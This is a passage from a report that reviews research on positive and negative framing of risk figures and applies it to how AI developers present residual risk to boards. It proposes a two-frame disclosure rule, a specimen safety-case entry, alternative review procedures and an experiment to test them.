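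A third experiment is inconclusive. Gamliel and Kreiner describe a study in which Bigman and colleagues (2010) told people about a vaccine against the human papillomavirus (HPV). One group read that it was effective against the strains that cause 70% of cervical cancers, another read that it was ineffective against the strains that cause 30%, and two more groups read both statements in opposite orders. The single statements changed how effective people thought the vaccine was, while the order of the combined statements had no significant effect. But a board's vote is more like recommending a vaccine than rating its effectiveness, and the single statements made little difference to whether people said they would recommend it. There was therefore almost no effect on recommendations for the combined statement to remove.

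### Adding a chart

A chart can show both outcomes at once without putting one before the other. Garcia-Retamero and Galesic (2010), in *How to Reduce the Effect of Framing on Messages About Health*, tested whether charts reduce the effect of wording in nationally representative samples of 492 Americans and 495 Germans. Participants read either the chance of surviving surgery or the chance of dying after it, then judged how risky the surgery was. Pie charts and bar charts almost completely removed the effect of the wording. Icon arrays, which are grids of small symbols with some marked, reduced it less. People who were poor with numbers were more susceptible to the wording in the first place.

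Those charts made both outcomes equally visible, whichever frame the text used, and that seems to be essential. Gamliel and Kreiner showed 70 students a pie chart with either the passing or the failing share in red and the rest in faint outline, while another 71 students read the same information in words. The framing effect was 0.94 with the chart, only slightly smaller than the 1.08 with words alone. A developer could therefore add a chart and still emphasize the outcome it preferred.

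Their final experiment, on 149 people, paired a pie chart with a sentence that mentioned both passing and failing. With only one share highlighted, the effect was 0.36. With both shares in strong colors, it was −0.25, meaning people who read about failing first gave slightly better ratings. Neither effect was statistically significant.

A sample of 74 people is too small to establish Gamliel and Kreiner's conclusion that the full combination eliminates the bias. The margin of error around −0.25 is about 0.46, so a small effect in the usual direction could remain. The comparison between the two kinds of chart also fell just short of significance (p = 0.065). The sentence contained no percentages, only the statement that some students pass and some fail, and the chart showed how many. The experiment therefore tested a chart in place of two numbers, whereas a safety case would probably include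 both the chart and the numbers.

A bigger problem for AI developers is that small risks are hard to see on a chart. Charts work well for surgery partly because its risks are large enough to draw. On a pie chart 10 centimeters across, a 0.1% slice would be 0.3 millimeters wide at the edge, so the reader would see only the safe portion. A bar chart has the same problem. An icon array of 1,000 symbols with one marked would at least make the failure visible, but icon arrays were the least effective charts in the American and German samples.

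### Where people's judgments settle

The experiments on order measure how much two groups' answers differ when both groups have read both figures. Other researchers have compared the answers of people who read a single combined version with those of people who read only one frame. This shows which single frame the combined version resembles in its effect.

The largest such trial is the one, mentioned earlier, in which a relative reduction in deaths made a new drug look better. It consisted of two postal surveys in Geneva, answered by 1,431 doctors and 1,121 recently discharged patients. All of them read about a hypothetical comparison in which the new drug saved more lives than the old one but caused more digestive side effects. Depending on the version, they read one of the following:

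- the survival rates, 96% for the new drug and 94% for the old one
- the death rates, 4% and 6%
- the relative reduction in deaths, one third
- all three.

Among doctors, 51.8% rated the new drug as better after reading the survival rates, 68.3% after the death rates and 93.8% after the relative reduction. When shown all three, 69.8% did. The patients' figures were almost the same, at 51.7%, 66.8%, 89.3% and 71.2%. Medical training did not noticeably reduce the effect.

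The researchers concluded that death rates were the least biased single format, because they gave nearly the same result as the full information, but that match could be a coincidence. For doctors, the three single-format results average 71.3%, which is just as close to the combined result of 69.8% as the death-rate result is. For patients, the average of 69.3% is closer to the combined result than the death-rate result is. Readers who saw the full information may have been averaging three impressions, one of them very favorable. The survival and death results alone average about 60%, so a statement with just those two frames, which the trial didn't test, might have produced a noticeably lower rating.

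In one study, showing medical students both frames produced answers closer to those given under the survival frame. Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, asked 404 Chinese medical students to choose between two cancer treatments. Of 100 patients who have surgery, 50 survive the operation and 40 are alive after five years. Of 100 who have radiation therapy, all survive the treatment but 20 are alive after five years. The students answered on a scale from 1 (confident in radiation) to 6 (confident in surgery), either for themselves or as a doctor advising a patient.

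Students giving advice averaged 3.41 with survival figures, 2.16 with death figures and 3.03 with both. The average with both was therefore about 70% of the way from the death average to the survival average. For students deciding for themselves, the averages were 2.64, 2.28 and 2.56, in the same order, and the differences between frames were not significant.

This study is weak evidence that wording has more influence on people who decide for others, an effect that would matter for boards. Its abstract reports a significant interaction between the wording and the person the participant was deciding for, but its results section reports no significant interaction. The participants were also first-year students playing the part of doctors.

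Results for graphs of survival over time were similar. Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, gave 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia a hypothetical decision about preventive surgery. Each person saw survival curves, mortality curves or both. According to Peng and colleagues, people who saw only mortality curves were significantly less likely to prefer surgery than the other two groups. Those who saw both curves chose much like those who saw only survival curves.

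In another experiment, by Peters and colleagues, people who read only the chance of having no side effect from a drug saw it as the least risky. Those who read only the chance of having a side effect saw it as the most risky, and those who read both were in between.

In the Geneva survey, and among the medical students and the jurors, showing both frames gave results close to those of whichever single frame made the treatment with better long-term survival look more attractive. That frame was the death rate for the new drug and the survival rate for surgery. Perhaps people notice an advantage if either description makes it clear, but with so few studies, the pattern may also be chance. It would be hard to apply to a board with one model to approve, since there is no second model for comparison.

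### Choices between gambles

Druckman (2001), in *Evaluating framing effects*, described the disease problem to people in terms of survival, mortality or both. The single-frame versions reproduced Tversky and Kahneman's result. Druckman argued that responses to the version with both frames show what people prefer when no particular frame is influencing them, so researchers can use those responses as a baseline for measuring how much each frame changes people's choices.

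This is a sensible way to measure a frame's influence, but it assumes that the combined version has no influence of its own. The order effect among the rail passengers is a reason to doubt that. If people answer differently depending on which figure comes first, the combined version gives two baselines, and there is no reason to think either is a better measure of what people really prefer.

Bernstein, Chapman and Elstein (1999), in *Framing Effects in Choices between Multioutcome Life-expectancy Lotteries*, were more cautious. Their participants chose between two extra drugs with the same average outcome, each of which could lengthen or shorten the 20 years of life that a basic drug provided. Before choosing, 116 people saw the extra drugs' effects stated separately (for example, a loss of five years), 100 saw the resulting totals (15 years), and another 100 saw both.

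The wording reversed people's preferences only when one version described the outcomes as losses and the other described them as gains. Seeing both versions removed or reduced the effect in some problems, but the people who saw both did not consistently choose the same way as either group that saw only one. Bernstein and colleagues thought that seeing both versions informed people more fully, but said it was unclear which choices showed people's "true preferences".

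*Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions* tested how much of the framing effect in the disease problem comes from incomplete descriptions of the options. The researchers wrote nine versions of the options in each frame, some mentioning only the good aspect, some only the bad and some both. They paired each gain version with each loss version, which gave 81 comparisons, and tested these on samples of 906 and 521 people. The size of the effect depended substantially on which aspects the options mentioned, but a considerable framing effect remained across the whole set.

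Most of the 81 comparisons involved at least one incomplete option, so the remaining effect doesn't mean that complete sentences fail. When both versions state both aspects of the certain option, the effect often disappears. Even then, the gain version can use "will be saved" and "will not be saved", while the loss version refers to dying. A writer who states both outcomes can still choose the words for them. "99.9% safe and 0.1% unsafe" has the same numbers as "a 0.1% chance of serious failure and a 99.9% chance of no serious failure", but the second version mentions failure twice.

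The table gives the main results for single and combined frames. A positive d means that the positive frame, or putting the positive figure first, led to better ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Single frames | Both frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamliel and Kreiner, words | 155 rail passengers | d = 0.62 | d = 0.52 between the two orders |
| Gamliel and Kreiner, pie charts | 149 people | Not tested; d = 0.36 with one share highlighted | d = −0.25 with both shares highlighted |
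| Kreiner and Gamliel, written | 400 online, including the spoken groups | d = 0.93 | d = 0.16 |
| Kreiner and Gamliel, spoken | As above | d = 1.18 | d = 0.09 |
| Geneva survey, doctors | 1,431 | New drug better: 51.8% (survival), 68.3% (deaths) | 69.8%, with the relative reduction as well |
| Geneva survey, patients | 1,121 | New drug better: 51.7% (survival), 66.8% (deaths) | 71.2%, with the relative reduction as well |
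| Peng and colleagues, advice to a patient | 404 students, including those deciding for themselves | Preference for surgery: 3.41 (survival), 2.16 (deaths) | 3.03 |
| Peng and colleagues, own treatment | As above | Preference for surgery: 2.64 (survival), 2.28 (deaths) | 2.56 |
| Armstrong and colleagues | 451 prospective jurors | Fewer preferred surgery with mortality curves | Closer to survival curves |

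### Making readers use the second figure

Psychologists have two main explanations for the effect of describing the same thing positively or negatively. One is that pleasant or unpleasant words bring similar associations to mind. The other is that people focus on the outcome mentioned and neglect the one left out. If neglect were the whole explanation, adding a figure for the omitted outcome should help only to the extent that people pay attention to it.

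In *The Role of Attention in Attribute Framing*, Kreiner and Gamliel (2018) tested this by asking people a question that directed them to the opposite frame before they gave their rating. The effect disappeared when the question was about the thing they were rating, but shrank only moderately when it was about something unrelated. They concluded that attention contributes to the effect and that associations may too.

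The wording of the final question can also reduce the framing effect. In three more recent experiments, Gamliel, Barokas and Kreiner, in *The Role of Attention in Framing*, described things as, for example, "75% success" or "25% failure", then asked how good or how bad they were. A question that went against the frame, such as how bad "75% success" was, reduced the effect when the information was in text and eliminated it when the information was in a graph, where people could see the part the description left out.

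This suggests that printing a second number in a board memo may reduce the effect less than asking directors about it. Before directors vote on a model described as "99.9% safe", the chair could ask them what would happen in the other 0.1% of cases. However, people also gave better ratings overall when asked "how good?" than when asked "how bad?". A ballot worded "Is this model safe enough?" may therefore make approval more likely, even if the memo above it includes both frames.

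The results may differ for very small risks. *Effects of likelihood framing on side effect expectations and nocebo side effects*, a set of experiments from 2026, included single-frame descriptions of side effects with chances of 0.1% and 0.01%. The difference between frames seemed larger for more likely side effects. If the effect is small at 0.1%, showing both frames would remove little. But participants could answer only in whole percentages, so the researchers could not have detected a change from 0.1% to, say, 0.4%, even though a board would consider that four times the risk.

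### What readers think of combined statements

Readers don't necessarily like having both frames. EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, tested statements about uncertainty in five focus groups with 39 people, including policy makers, technical specialists, industry representatives, campaigners and members of the public. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* (Hart, Maxim and colleagues, 2019) reports that no group had a majority that preferred a combined statement that gave the positive version, then "in other words" and the negative version.

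Many of these people worked with EFSA's scientific advice, so they were closer to regulators than most participants in framing research. But the groups were small and discussed only one statement in alternative frames. The positive version gave about an 80% chance that consumers' exposure was within the safe level, and the negative version gave about a 20% chance that it was above that level. The two differed in more than their frame, because the positive version also began with "based on what we know" and the negative one with "given the uncertainties".

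The negative version made participants reconsider the risk, and some then judged it higher and others lower. The positive version left their judgments mostly unchanged. A regulator might want the version that makes its staff reconsider, even if they find it less pleasant to read.

In a follow-up online survey with more than 1,900 responses, far more people ranked the positive version first for clarity and understanding. But the survey always showed that version first, and Hart and colleagues acknowledge that the order may explain part of the difference.

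Some readers find a combined statement patronizing. *Evidence-based patient choice*, a decision aid for men with prostate cancer, gave the chance of each side effect out of 100 and then the chance of avoiding it, and some readers felt talked down to. A director who can work out the second figure from the first may feel the same, and may skip the second figure or think less of the writer.

The researchers made the booklet less repetitive by describing the good outcome in other words. The new version said that 45 men in 100 have permanent impotence and that 55 "will have their original level of sexual activity", instead of saying that 45 experience impotence and 55 do not. This changed the meaning, because a man could avoid permanent impotence and still not return to his original level. An AI developer trying to avoid repetition could make the same mistake by writing that a model has a 0.1%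 chance of serious failure and will otherwise "operate safely", which is as ambiguous as "99.9% safe".

### Consistent judgments and better ones

Most of these experiments measure whether two groups agree, not whether either group is right. Suppose 100 directors consider a model with a 0.1% chance of serious failure. 60 would approve it after reading the positive frame, and 45 would after reading the negative frame. If they read both frames, 58 would approve it whichever came first, so the gap of 15 would disappear.

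Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a serious failure would be. Under the expected utility rule described earlier, the directors should refuse if a serious failure is more than 999 times as bad as a year without one is good. If it is 2,000 times as bad, the two-frame format leads 13 more directors to the wrong decision than the negative frame alone would. If it is 500 times as bad, the format leads those 13 to the right decision. These numbers are invented, but a researcher who reported only the gap would count both cases as a success.

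Researchers need a question with a correct answer to show that people judge better. Armstrong and colleagues tested whether jurors could read the curves correctly. Jurors who saw both survival and mortality curves answered more accurately than those who saw only mortality curves. But jurors who saw only survival curves also did better than the mortality-only group, so the benefit may have come from the survival curves rather than from seeing both.

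The Geneva survey is harder to interpret because it asked doctors how the two treatments compared, not just which drug saved more lives. The new drug saved more lives but had more side effects, so preferring the old one was not clearly wrong. If the question had been only about survival, the new drug would have been the correct answer, and doctors who read the relative reduction chose it most often. By that standard, the format that the researchers considered the most biased produced the most accurate answers, and doctors were less accurate when given full information than when given the relative reduction alone.

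Fuller information changes some people's minds. In a trial by Carling and colleagues on medicine for high blood pressure, people made a decision after seeing one description of the risk, then saw a fuller one. Of those who first saw the chance of illness over ten years, 28.2% changed their decision, compared with 23.8% of those who first saw the chance of staying well. The similar rates give little reason to think that either frame alone leads people to the decision they would make with more information. They don't show whether the people who changed their minds were better off.

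Consistency still helps a regulator treat similar developers alike, even if its staff are too strict or too lenient with all of them. The rail passenger result suggests that this fairness could depend on every developer presenting the two figures in the same order.

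## What would a two-frame requirement say, and what are the alternatives?

A two-frame rule for AI would have to make developers print both figures, fix their order, define failure, and cover what the presenter says aloud. It would still govern only how developers state the risk, so a regulator might gain more from procedures that test the estimate or the people relying on it. Medicine and food safety already have advice on which frame to use, but it conflicts, and none of it is legally binding.

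### Existing rules and advice

Decision aids are booklets, videos and websites that help patients choose between treatments. In *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)*, Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) revised the criteria for these aids through a Delphi process, in which a panel rates proposals over several rounds. Under the criteria, writers should present probabilities "using both positive and negative frames", though they are expected to give the chances of each outcome only where reliable estimates exist. People use the standards to write, assess and certify decision aids, so a certifying body could reject an aid that gave only survival rates. The new version downgrades a criterion on the uncertainty around probabilities to "enhancing". An AI rule should probably not copy this change, because the uncertainty can matter more than the estimate.

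*Strategies to help patients understand risks* (Paling, 2003) advises doctors never to give only the negative frame and ideally to give both. Its example contrasts a 97 in 100 chance of being cured with a 3 in 100 chance of dying, which doesn't account for patients who survive without being cured. PIF, a UK organisation for people who produce health information, cites a stricter version, in which treatment succeeds for 97 patients in 100 and fails for 3.

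In EFSA's guidance, Hart and colleagues tell communicators to use one frame rather than two. General readers get a single figure, expressed "positively" as the percentage certainty of whichever outcome EFSA considers more likely, even if that outcome is bad. If EFSA thought it 95% likely that consumers were exceeding a safe level, communicators would report that figure. The rule exists because "5% certain" can sound like weak support for a claim that the experts think is probably false. Better-informed readers get the same figure, followed by the main reasons why the outcome might or might not occur. A board might learn more from those reasons than from a second number it could work out by subtraction.

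*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends the negative frame for reports to executives on AI safety cases, because the positive frame may encourage risk-taking. It cites evidence that patients accept a drug more readily under the positive frame. This shows that wording affects decisions, but not that the more cautious decision is the right one.

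Paling's advice conflicts with theirs, perhaps because they have different readers in mind. A frightened patient may refuse a treatment that would help, while an executive with a product to launch already has a reason to accept the risk. Giving both frames is a reasonable compromise when the writer doesn't know whether the reader is inclined to accept the risk or reject it.

### A specimen entry

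The entry below uses the invented figures from earlier examples. The developer puts the risk at 0.1% if its safety argument is sound, and the reviewers think there is a 1 in 20 chance that the argument is unsound.

| Element | Specimen text | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Both frames | "If the safety argument is sound, this model has a 0.1% chance of causing at least one serious failure in its first year and a 99.9% chance of causing none." | States both outcomes, without the ambiguous word "safe" |
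| Confidence in the argument | "There is a 1 in 20 chance that the argument is unsound, and the chance of serious failure could then be 10%. Allowing for this, the overall chances are 0.6% and 99.4%." | Shows how far doubt raises the risk |
| Equal prominence | Both figures in the same size and type wherever either appears | Stops one figure from becoming a footnote |
| Chart | 1,000 squares, with 994 in blue for no serious failure and six in orange for at least one, and labels beside them | Makes the smaller outcome visible |
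| Reference class | "One model, all users together, for 12 months from release. These figures lapse if the model or its safeguards change." | Says what the percentages count |
| Severity | "A serious failure is one incident that costs at least $5 million or kills or severely injures anyone. The 0.1% includes 0.09% for an outage costing about $10 million and 0.01% for an attack costing about $10 billion. There is also a 2% chance of a year with only lesser harm." | Separates a costly year from a disaster |

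Of the six orange squares, one represents the risk that remains if the argument is sound, and five represent the risk that it is unsound. A developer could label the squares this way to show directors where most of the risk comes from.

The entry gives the risk as a percentage and the doubt about the argument as "1 in 20" so that readers don't confuse them. To avoid the same confusion, Hart and colleagues give the certainty as a percentage and the risk as a count, as in "90% certain that at most 3 in 10,000 sheep would be affected". Counting cases suits sheep better than a single AI model because there are many sheep to count.

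A developer might prefer to write "less than 0.1%". Hart and colleagues review research in which "less than" drew readers' attention to the event not happening, while "more than" did the opposite. So "less than 0.1%" would restore some of the positive frame's reassurance, even in a sentence about failure. Hart and colleagues suggest that assessors who can give only a one-sided limit also give the probability for a second, more serious level, so that readers don't fix on a single number.

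The chart should also weaken the effect of wording, although an evidence review for IPDAS notes that visual displays help people more if they read graphs well. The review also notes that positively and negatively framed stories can make people worse at recalling probabilities and can change their choices, so the specimen does not describe what a failure might be like.

### How a presenter could comply and still steer

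A developer could include every element of this entry and still influence the decision, most simply by reversing the sentence so that it opens with 99.9%. The order of the figures mattered in at least one experiment, so the rule should set one order for every developer. The specimen puts failure first, which may make readers slightly more cautious. A regulator that wanted to avoid this could give each order to half its panel, but then panel members would be reading different documents.

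The developer could also put a heading such as "Assessment confirms model is ready for release" above the entry. EFSA requires titles and headlines to express the same certainty as the assessment beneath them. A stricter rule would prescribe a neutral title, such as "Residual risk in the first year", and require both figures wherever the developer mentions either one, including in the executive summary.

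In the meeting, the presenter could hand out the entry and then talk only about the 99.9%. This is a serious gap, because the managers who decided what to do about Columbia relied on a short oral summary. The presenter could be required to read the entry aloud, word for word, before any discussion. It would also help if a reviewer with doubts about the case spoke next, and if the minutes recorded what both said.

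Changing the definition of failure would be harder to notice. If the developer raised the cost threshold from $5 million to $100 million, the $10 million outage would no longer count. Without any change to the model, the headline risk would fall from 0.1% to 0.01%, and "99.9%" would become "99.99%". The regulator should set the definition before the developer calculates the risk and require a separate figure for each level of harm.

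A developer could also sway readers with a comparison, such as by saying that the risk is "90% lower than for our previous model". Hart and colleagues cite experiments in which a relative figure swayed people even when the absolute figure appeared beside it. They also describe research in which an event seemed more remote to people when its forecast probability had fallen to 30% than when it had risen to 30%. To prevent this, the rule could allow comparisons only with systems the regulator had chosen in advance, and require them to use the same units and both frames.

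No rule can cover a presenter's tone of voice or how much time the agenda allows for questions. But the entry would still give directors something to check the presentation against, and a later investigator could see what information the directors had.

### When there is no defensible number

Verbal ratings such as "low" have no exact positive equivalent, so the rule would need separate provisions for them. A common vocabulary would help only if it suited very small risks. EFSA's scale, which Hart and colleagues reproduce, defines "very unlikely" as 5–10% and ends with "almost impossible" at 0–1%. A director who knew that scale would take Anthropic's "very unlikely" to mean at least 5%. The lowest band also covers both a 0.1% chance of catastrophe and a one-in-ten-million chance, which is 10,000 times smaller. A scale for AI would need a separate band for each tenfold change in probability.

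The developer should always put the band's numbers before the word. According to Hart and colleagues, English-speaking readers interpret "66–90% certain (likely)" more consistently than the same expression with the word first. They also prefer "low probability" to "unlikely", which they report people tend to use for outcomes that will not happen at all.

When the experts can defend a range but not a single figure, the developer could report a 0.01–0.1% chance of serious failure and a 99.9–99.99% chance of none, and state how sure the experts are that the true figure lies within that range.

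If even a range would be guesswork, the developer should say that nobody can assess the probability. In the fungal toxin assessment mentioned earlier, for example, EFSA's experts reported that they could not reach a conclusion for cattle, horses and several other animals because they lacked data. EFSA tells its communicators not to soften such a statement with language that suggests a conclusion. "We cannot assess the risk but believe it to be low" would break that rule.

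An AI developer that cannot assess a risk should also have to list its unresolved doubts, describe the worst harm it considers plausible and say what evidence it would need to make an estimate. Since the burden of proof lies with the developer, the decision-maker should normally treat "cannot assess" as a failure to make the case. The board could still allow a small trial in which any harm would be limited.

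This default gives developers a reason to invent a number if they can get a full release with a weak one but only a trial with an honest "cannot assess". Reviewers would therefore need the power to reject a number and treat the risk as unassessed.

### Alternative procedures

The other proposals mostly deal with problems that both frames leave untouched. A regulator could combine them, but each one takes time or expertise.

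| Procedure | Main problem it addresses | Could the summary's wording still sway the decision? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-frame entry | One-sided description of the figure | Yes, but probably less | Drafting and policing the format |
| Threshold set in advance | Standards that shift with the wording | Only if the rule leaves room for judgment | Agreement on how much risk to accept |
| Reviewers estimate first | The developer's influence on reviewers | Yes, for the board | Months of expert time |
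| Confidence chart and signed statement | A confident claim with weak support | Yes | Ratings that are hard to justify |
| Challenges at every step | Hazards that the developer overlooked | Yes | Extra work throughout development |
| Decision-maker's own statement | Approval without understanding | Perhaps less | Executives' time, and someone to examine them |

#### Setting the threshold first

A board can set a limit on acceptable risk before it sees an estimate. If the directors judge that a serious failure would be 500 times as bad as a year without one is good, their limit under the expected utility rule described earlier is 1/501, or about 0.2%. A risk of 0.1% is then within the limit whichever frame the developer uses.

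Barrett and colleagues (2025) similarly suggest defining "unacceptable risk" as more than a set probability of losing more than a set amount of money or number of lives. The definition must also specify which estimate counts. In the specimen, the 0.1% estimate is within the 0.2% limit, but the 0.6% estimate, which allows for doubt, is three times the limit.

Wording could influence the directors when they choose the limit, though they would not yet have a finished product waiting for approval. A bigger worry is that the procedure makes the decision depend on the estimate without making the estimate more accurate. A developer that knows the limit is 0.2% has a strong incentive to produce an estimate just below it, such as 0.19%.

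#### Letting reviewers estimate the risk first

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* suggests that reviewers form their own view of the residual risk and of the weakest parts of the argument before they read the developer's. Each reviewer would do this alone before the group meets, to reduce group-think.

Reviewers who estimate the risk without seeing "99.9% safe" can't be swayed by it, which avoids a bias that averaging several opinions would not remove. Comparing their estimate with the developer's could also expose a bad estimate. If the reviewers put the risk at 1% and the developer put it at 0.1%, the board would know to ask why.

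The review took about four person-months for one round. A similar review would need about four people working full time to finish within the 30 days that Anthropic allows for outside comments. The procedure is also untested on residual risk, because the reviewers found so many unresolved doubts in Google DeepMind's case that they could not assess the risk. Even a separate estimate is only partly independent when the developer has chosen and described the evidence, because test results that leave out a dangerous use will mislead both sides.

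#### Reporting confidence to executives

Besides the negative frame, Barrett and colleagues propose a chart that rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement and the numerical confidence in the claim. Readers could then see when a confident headline rests on weak evidence. An evaluator could also sign a "sentencing statement" that explains why the case is convincing, which doubts the evaluator explored and what evidence would disprove the claim.

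Their model statement begins with the judgment that the system "satisfies the claim" that it poses no unacceptable risk. This positive frame goes against their own advice, and an evaluator in a hurry could sign it too easily. A blank form on which the evaluator lists the main reasons to refuse before giving a verdict might work better.

The numerical rating is the hardest part to defend. Barrett and colleagues tested it on one small piece of a safety case, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take the system offline within seven days. The claim depended on seven elements. If all seven must hold and are independent, confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each element, so 95% overall requires about 99.3% for each. With illustrative values between 60% and 90% for the elements, confidence in the claim was about 17%.

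This method also penalises thoroughness, because adding an eighth element with 99% confidence would lower the total from 95% to about 94%, even if it made the argument more complete. Barrett and colleagues conclude that such numbers are better for comparing versions of a safety case than for deciding whether to trust one, but an executive who saw "17%" on a chart might not realise this.

#### Looking for ways the system may be unsafe

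Haddon-Cave wanted to change how safety engineers think by renaming the safety case, whereas Hawkins changes the steps they follow. After writing each level of the argument, the developers stop and list the significant ways in which it could be wrong. They can answer a challenge in five ways:

- show that it is mistaken
- change the system or the argument
- give reasons to trust the disputed evidence
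- show that operators will take the necessary precautions
- monitor the system for signs that the challenge was right.

Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump. The first draft of its safety case covers low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection. The challenges include the possibility that hospital staff will use the pump in unplanned ways and a report that its materials can cause allergic reactions. A risk figure based on the first draft would have left out allergic reactions, whichever frame it used.

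The developers record every challenge and answer to show later readers why they accepted the argument. This work continues throughout development, and Hawkins limits it to challenges that could seriously threaten the case. But the developers decide which challenges are that serious, and they usually want the system approved. They could fill the record with objections that are easy to answer, which might reassure a board more than a short safety case would. Hawkins does include an independent review later in the process. The pump is a simple teaching example and doesn't show how often the method finds hazards that matter.

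#### Testing the decision-maker's understanding

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the person who accepts the risk sign a statement beginning "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D" and then support it. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the consequences of the decision, and why this is the right decision to be making. The last part could be useful when a memo offers only immediate deployment or a costly delay, because it would prompt the board to ask about a smaller release.

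For each subject, the decision-maker should be able to reason through the case, explain it, predict how it would change, challenge it and revise it. A director might have to explain the specimen entry without notes, or predict how the 0.1% would change if a key test proved unreliable. In another test, the decision-maker has to find the flaw in a plausible piece of AI-generated reasoning. Directors can rely on experts for parts they can't reconstruct, but they must say why that trust is justified. They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. If it does, they must fill the gap, justify relying on someone else or decline to decide.

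The tests could reduce the influence of a single sentence, since a director who can explain where the 0.1% comes from relies less on how it is worded. But Barrett and colleagues have designed the tests without trying them on anyone. If a company's chief executive is the person who accepts the risk, it is also unclear who would tell him or her about a failed test.

Understanding may not be enough, since discussion made the development economists more accurate but did not clearly reduce the effect of wording on their choices. A director could pass a test of understanding and still be more comfortable approving a proposal described as 99.9% safe than the same proposal described as carrying a 0.1% risk.

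## How could we test whether the requirement improves decisions?

Researchers could test a two-frame rule by giving people the same safety cases in different wordings and comparing their verdicts. The experiment would need well over 1,000 participants, who would be hard to recruit because few people approve AI systems for a living. It would also need a definition of a better decision, because nobody knows the correct verdict on most safety cases. Outcomes don't reliably show whether a decision was right, since a model that was too dangerous to deploy may run for a year without a serious failure, and a model that was a reasonable risk may fail.

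### What counts as a better decision?

Researchers can measure four things without knowing the correct verdict:

- consistency, meaning that people reach the same verdict whichever frame they read, or read first
- sensitivity, meaning that they approve low-risk models more often than high-risk ones
- understanding, meaning that they can explain what the figure says
- agreement with a limit, meaning that their verdict fits the highest risk they had said they would accept.

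A format can do well on one of these and badly on another. In the invented results below, every director has set a limit of 0.2%. Half the models carry a yearly risk of 0.01%, and the other half carry a yearly risk of 1%. In each pair of percentages, the first is the approval rate when the positive frame appears alone or first, and the second is the rate when the negative frame does.

| Format | Approve the 0.01% model | Approve the 1% model | Gap due to wording | Response to risk | Verdicts that fit the limit |
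|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 80%, 65% | 40%, 25% | 15 points | 40 points | 70% |
| Both frames; everyone refuses | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Both frames; everyone approves | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Both frames; directors judge the risk better | 90%, 90% | 10%, 10% | 0 | 80 points | 90% |

All three two-frame formats are perfectly consistent, but two of them produce worse verdicts than a single frame does.

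Understanding can improve without changing decisions. Brick, McDowell and Freeman (2020), in *Risk communication in tables versus text*, gave 2,305 people in the UK the same facts about a treatment as either a table or a paragraph. Table readers answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, and text readers 69.7%. But nearly the same share of each group would have recommended the treatment to a relative (63.4% of table readers and 61.3% of text readers). A test's questions also need to check whether readers understand what a figure counts. About 8% of the people who left comments asked for a bigger sample, and many of them seem to have thought that "out of 100" meant the researchers had studied only 100 people.

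A test of sensitivity could follow *Understanding and Increasing Policymakers' Sensitivity to Program Impact* (Toma and Bell, 2022), which asked 191 US federal officials for the highest cost at which they would fund various invented programs, some with up to 1,000 times the impact of others. The officials' valuations had an elasticity of 0.33, so a program with 1,000 times the impact was worth only about ten times as much to them. Showing two versions of a program side by side raised the elasticity to 0.59. A calculator that converted the total cost into a yearly cost for each person helped raised it to 0.53. The calculator gave the officials no new facts, so presentation alone made them more sensitive to impact.

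Verdicts on safety cases, however, should depend on whether the risk exceeds a limit. A director with a limit of 0.2% should approve models with a risk of 0.01% or 0.1% and refuse one with a risk of 1%. Researchers should therefore look for a drop in approvals around the limit, not a steady decline as risk rises.

*The Effect of How Outcomes Are Framed on Decisions* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2010) tested whether decisions match people's own priorities. This is the trial mentioned earlier, in which about a quarter of people changed their minds after seeing fuller information. The 1,528 Norwegian volunteers said how much they cared about avoiding heart disease and stroke, and about the side effects and inconvenience of blood pressure medicine. In every group, people who cared more about the benefit relative to the drawbacks were more likely to choose the medicine.

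The share of people who chose the medicine was 66.4% when they read how many people would become ill and 55.9% when they read how many would stay well. The negative frame favored the medicine because it described the illness that the medicine helps to prevent. After everyone had seen all the wordings and more detailed information, the share fell to 46.9%. The share under the positive frame was therefore closer to the better-informed result, though the extra information may explain the change as much as the extra wordings do.

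These ratings of importance don't give a cutoff for any one person. On average, participants gave the two drawbacks a higher combined score than the benefit, yet two-thirds chose the medicine at first. A director's limit on acceptable risk, such as 0.2%, is easier to compare with a verdict. But setting a limit might make directors less susceptible to wording, so researchers should ask for it some weeks before the experiment. They should also ask for it in both frames, in case the wording of the question affects the answer.

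Readers' preference for a wording is a poor measure of whether it improves decisions. *How Should the Impact of Different Presentations of Treatment Effects* (Carling, Kristoffersen and colleagues, 2008) reports a pilot trial with 770 people that compared six ways of describing how much statins reduce heart disease. About half of the participants liked the relative reduction best, but people who had seen only that version had three to six times the odds of accepting the drug, across a wide range of priorities.

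### A four-arm experiment

Researchers could write shortened safety cases about invented models, each a few pages long, with the same benefits, cost of delay and definition of serious failure. Because the models are invented, the researchers can set the true risk, for example at 0.01%, 0.03%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% a year. They would then assign each participant at random to one of four wordings. For a risk of 0.1%, these would be:

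| Arm | Statement of residual risk |
|---|---|
| Positive only | "A 99.9% chance of no serious failure in the first year" |
| Negative only | "A 0.1% chance of at least one serious failure in the first year" |
| Both, positive first | "A 99.9% chance of no serious failure in the first year and a 0.1% chance of at least one" |
| Both, negative first | "A 0.1% chance of at least one serious failure in the first year and a 99.9% chance of none" |

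Participants would approve or refuse each model, then answer questions about the figure. If the format works, the order of the frames in the two combined arms should affect decisions much less than the choice of frame does in the two single-frame arms, and more decisions should fit the participants' limits.

At least one safety case should contain a flaw that an attentive reader could notice. For example, it might state a risk of 0.1% when the true risk is 1%, because the tests left out a dangerous use. Seeing two numbers that add up to 100% might make directors less likely to look for such a flaw, and cases without a flaw would not reveal this effect.

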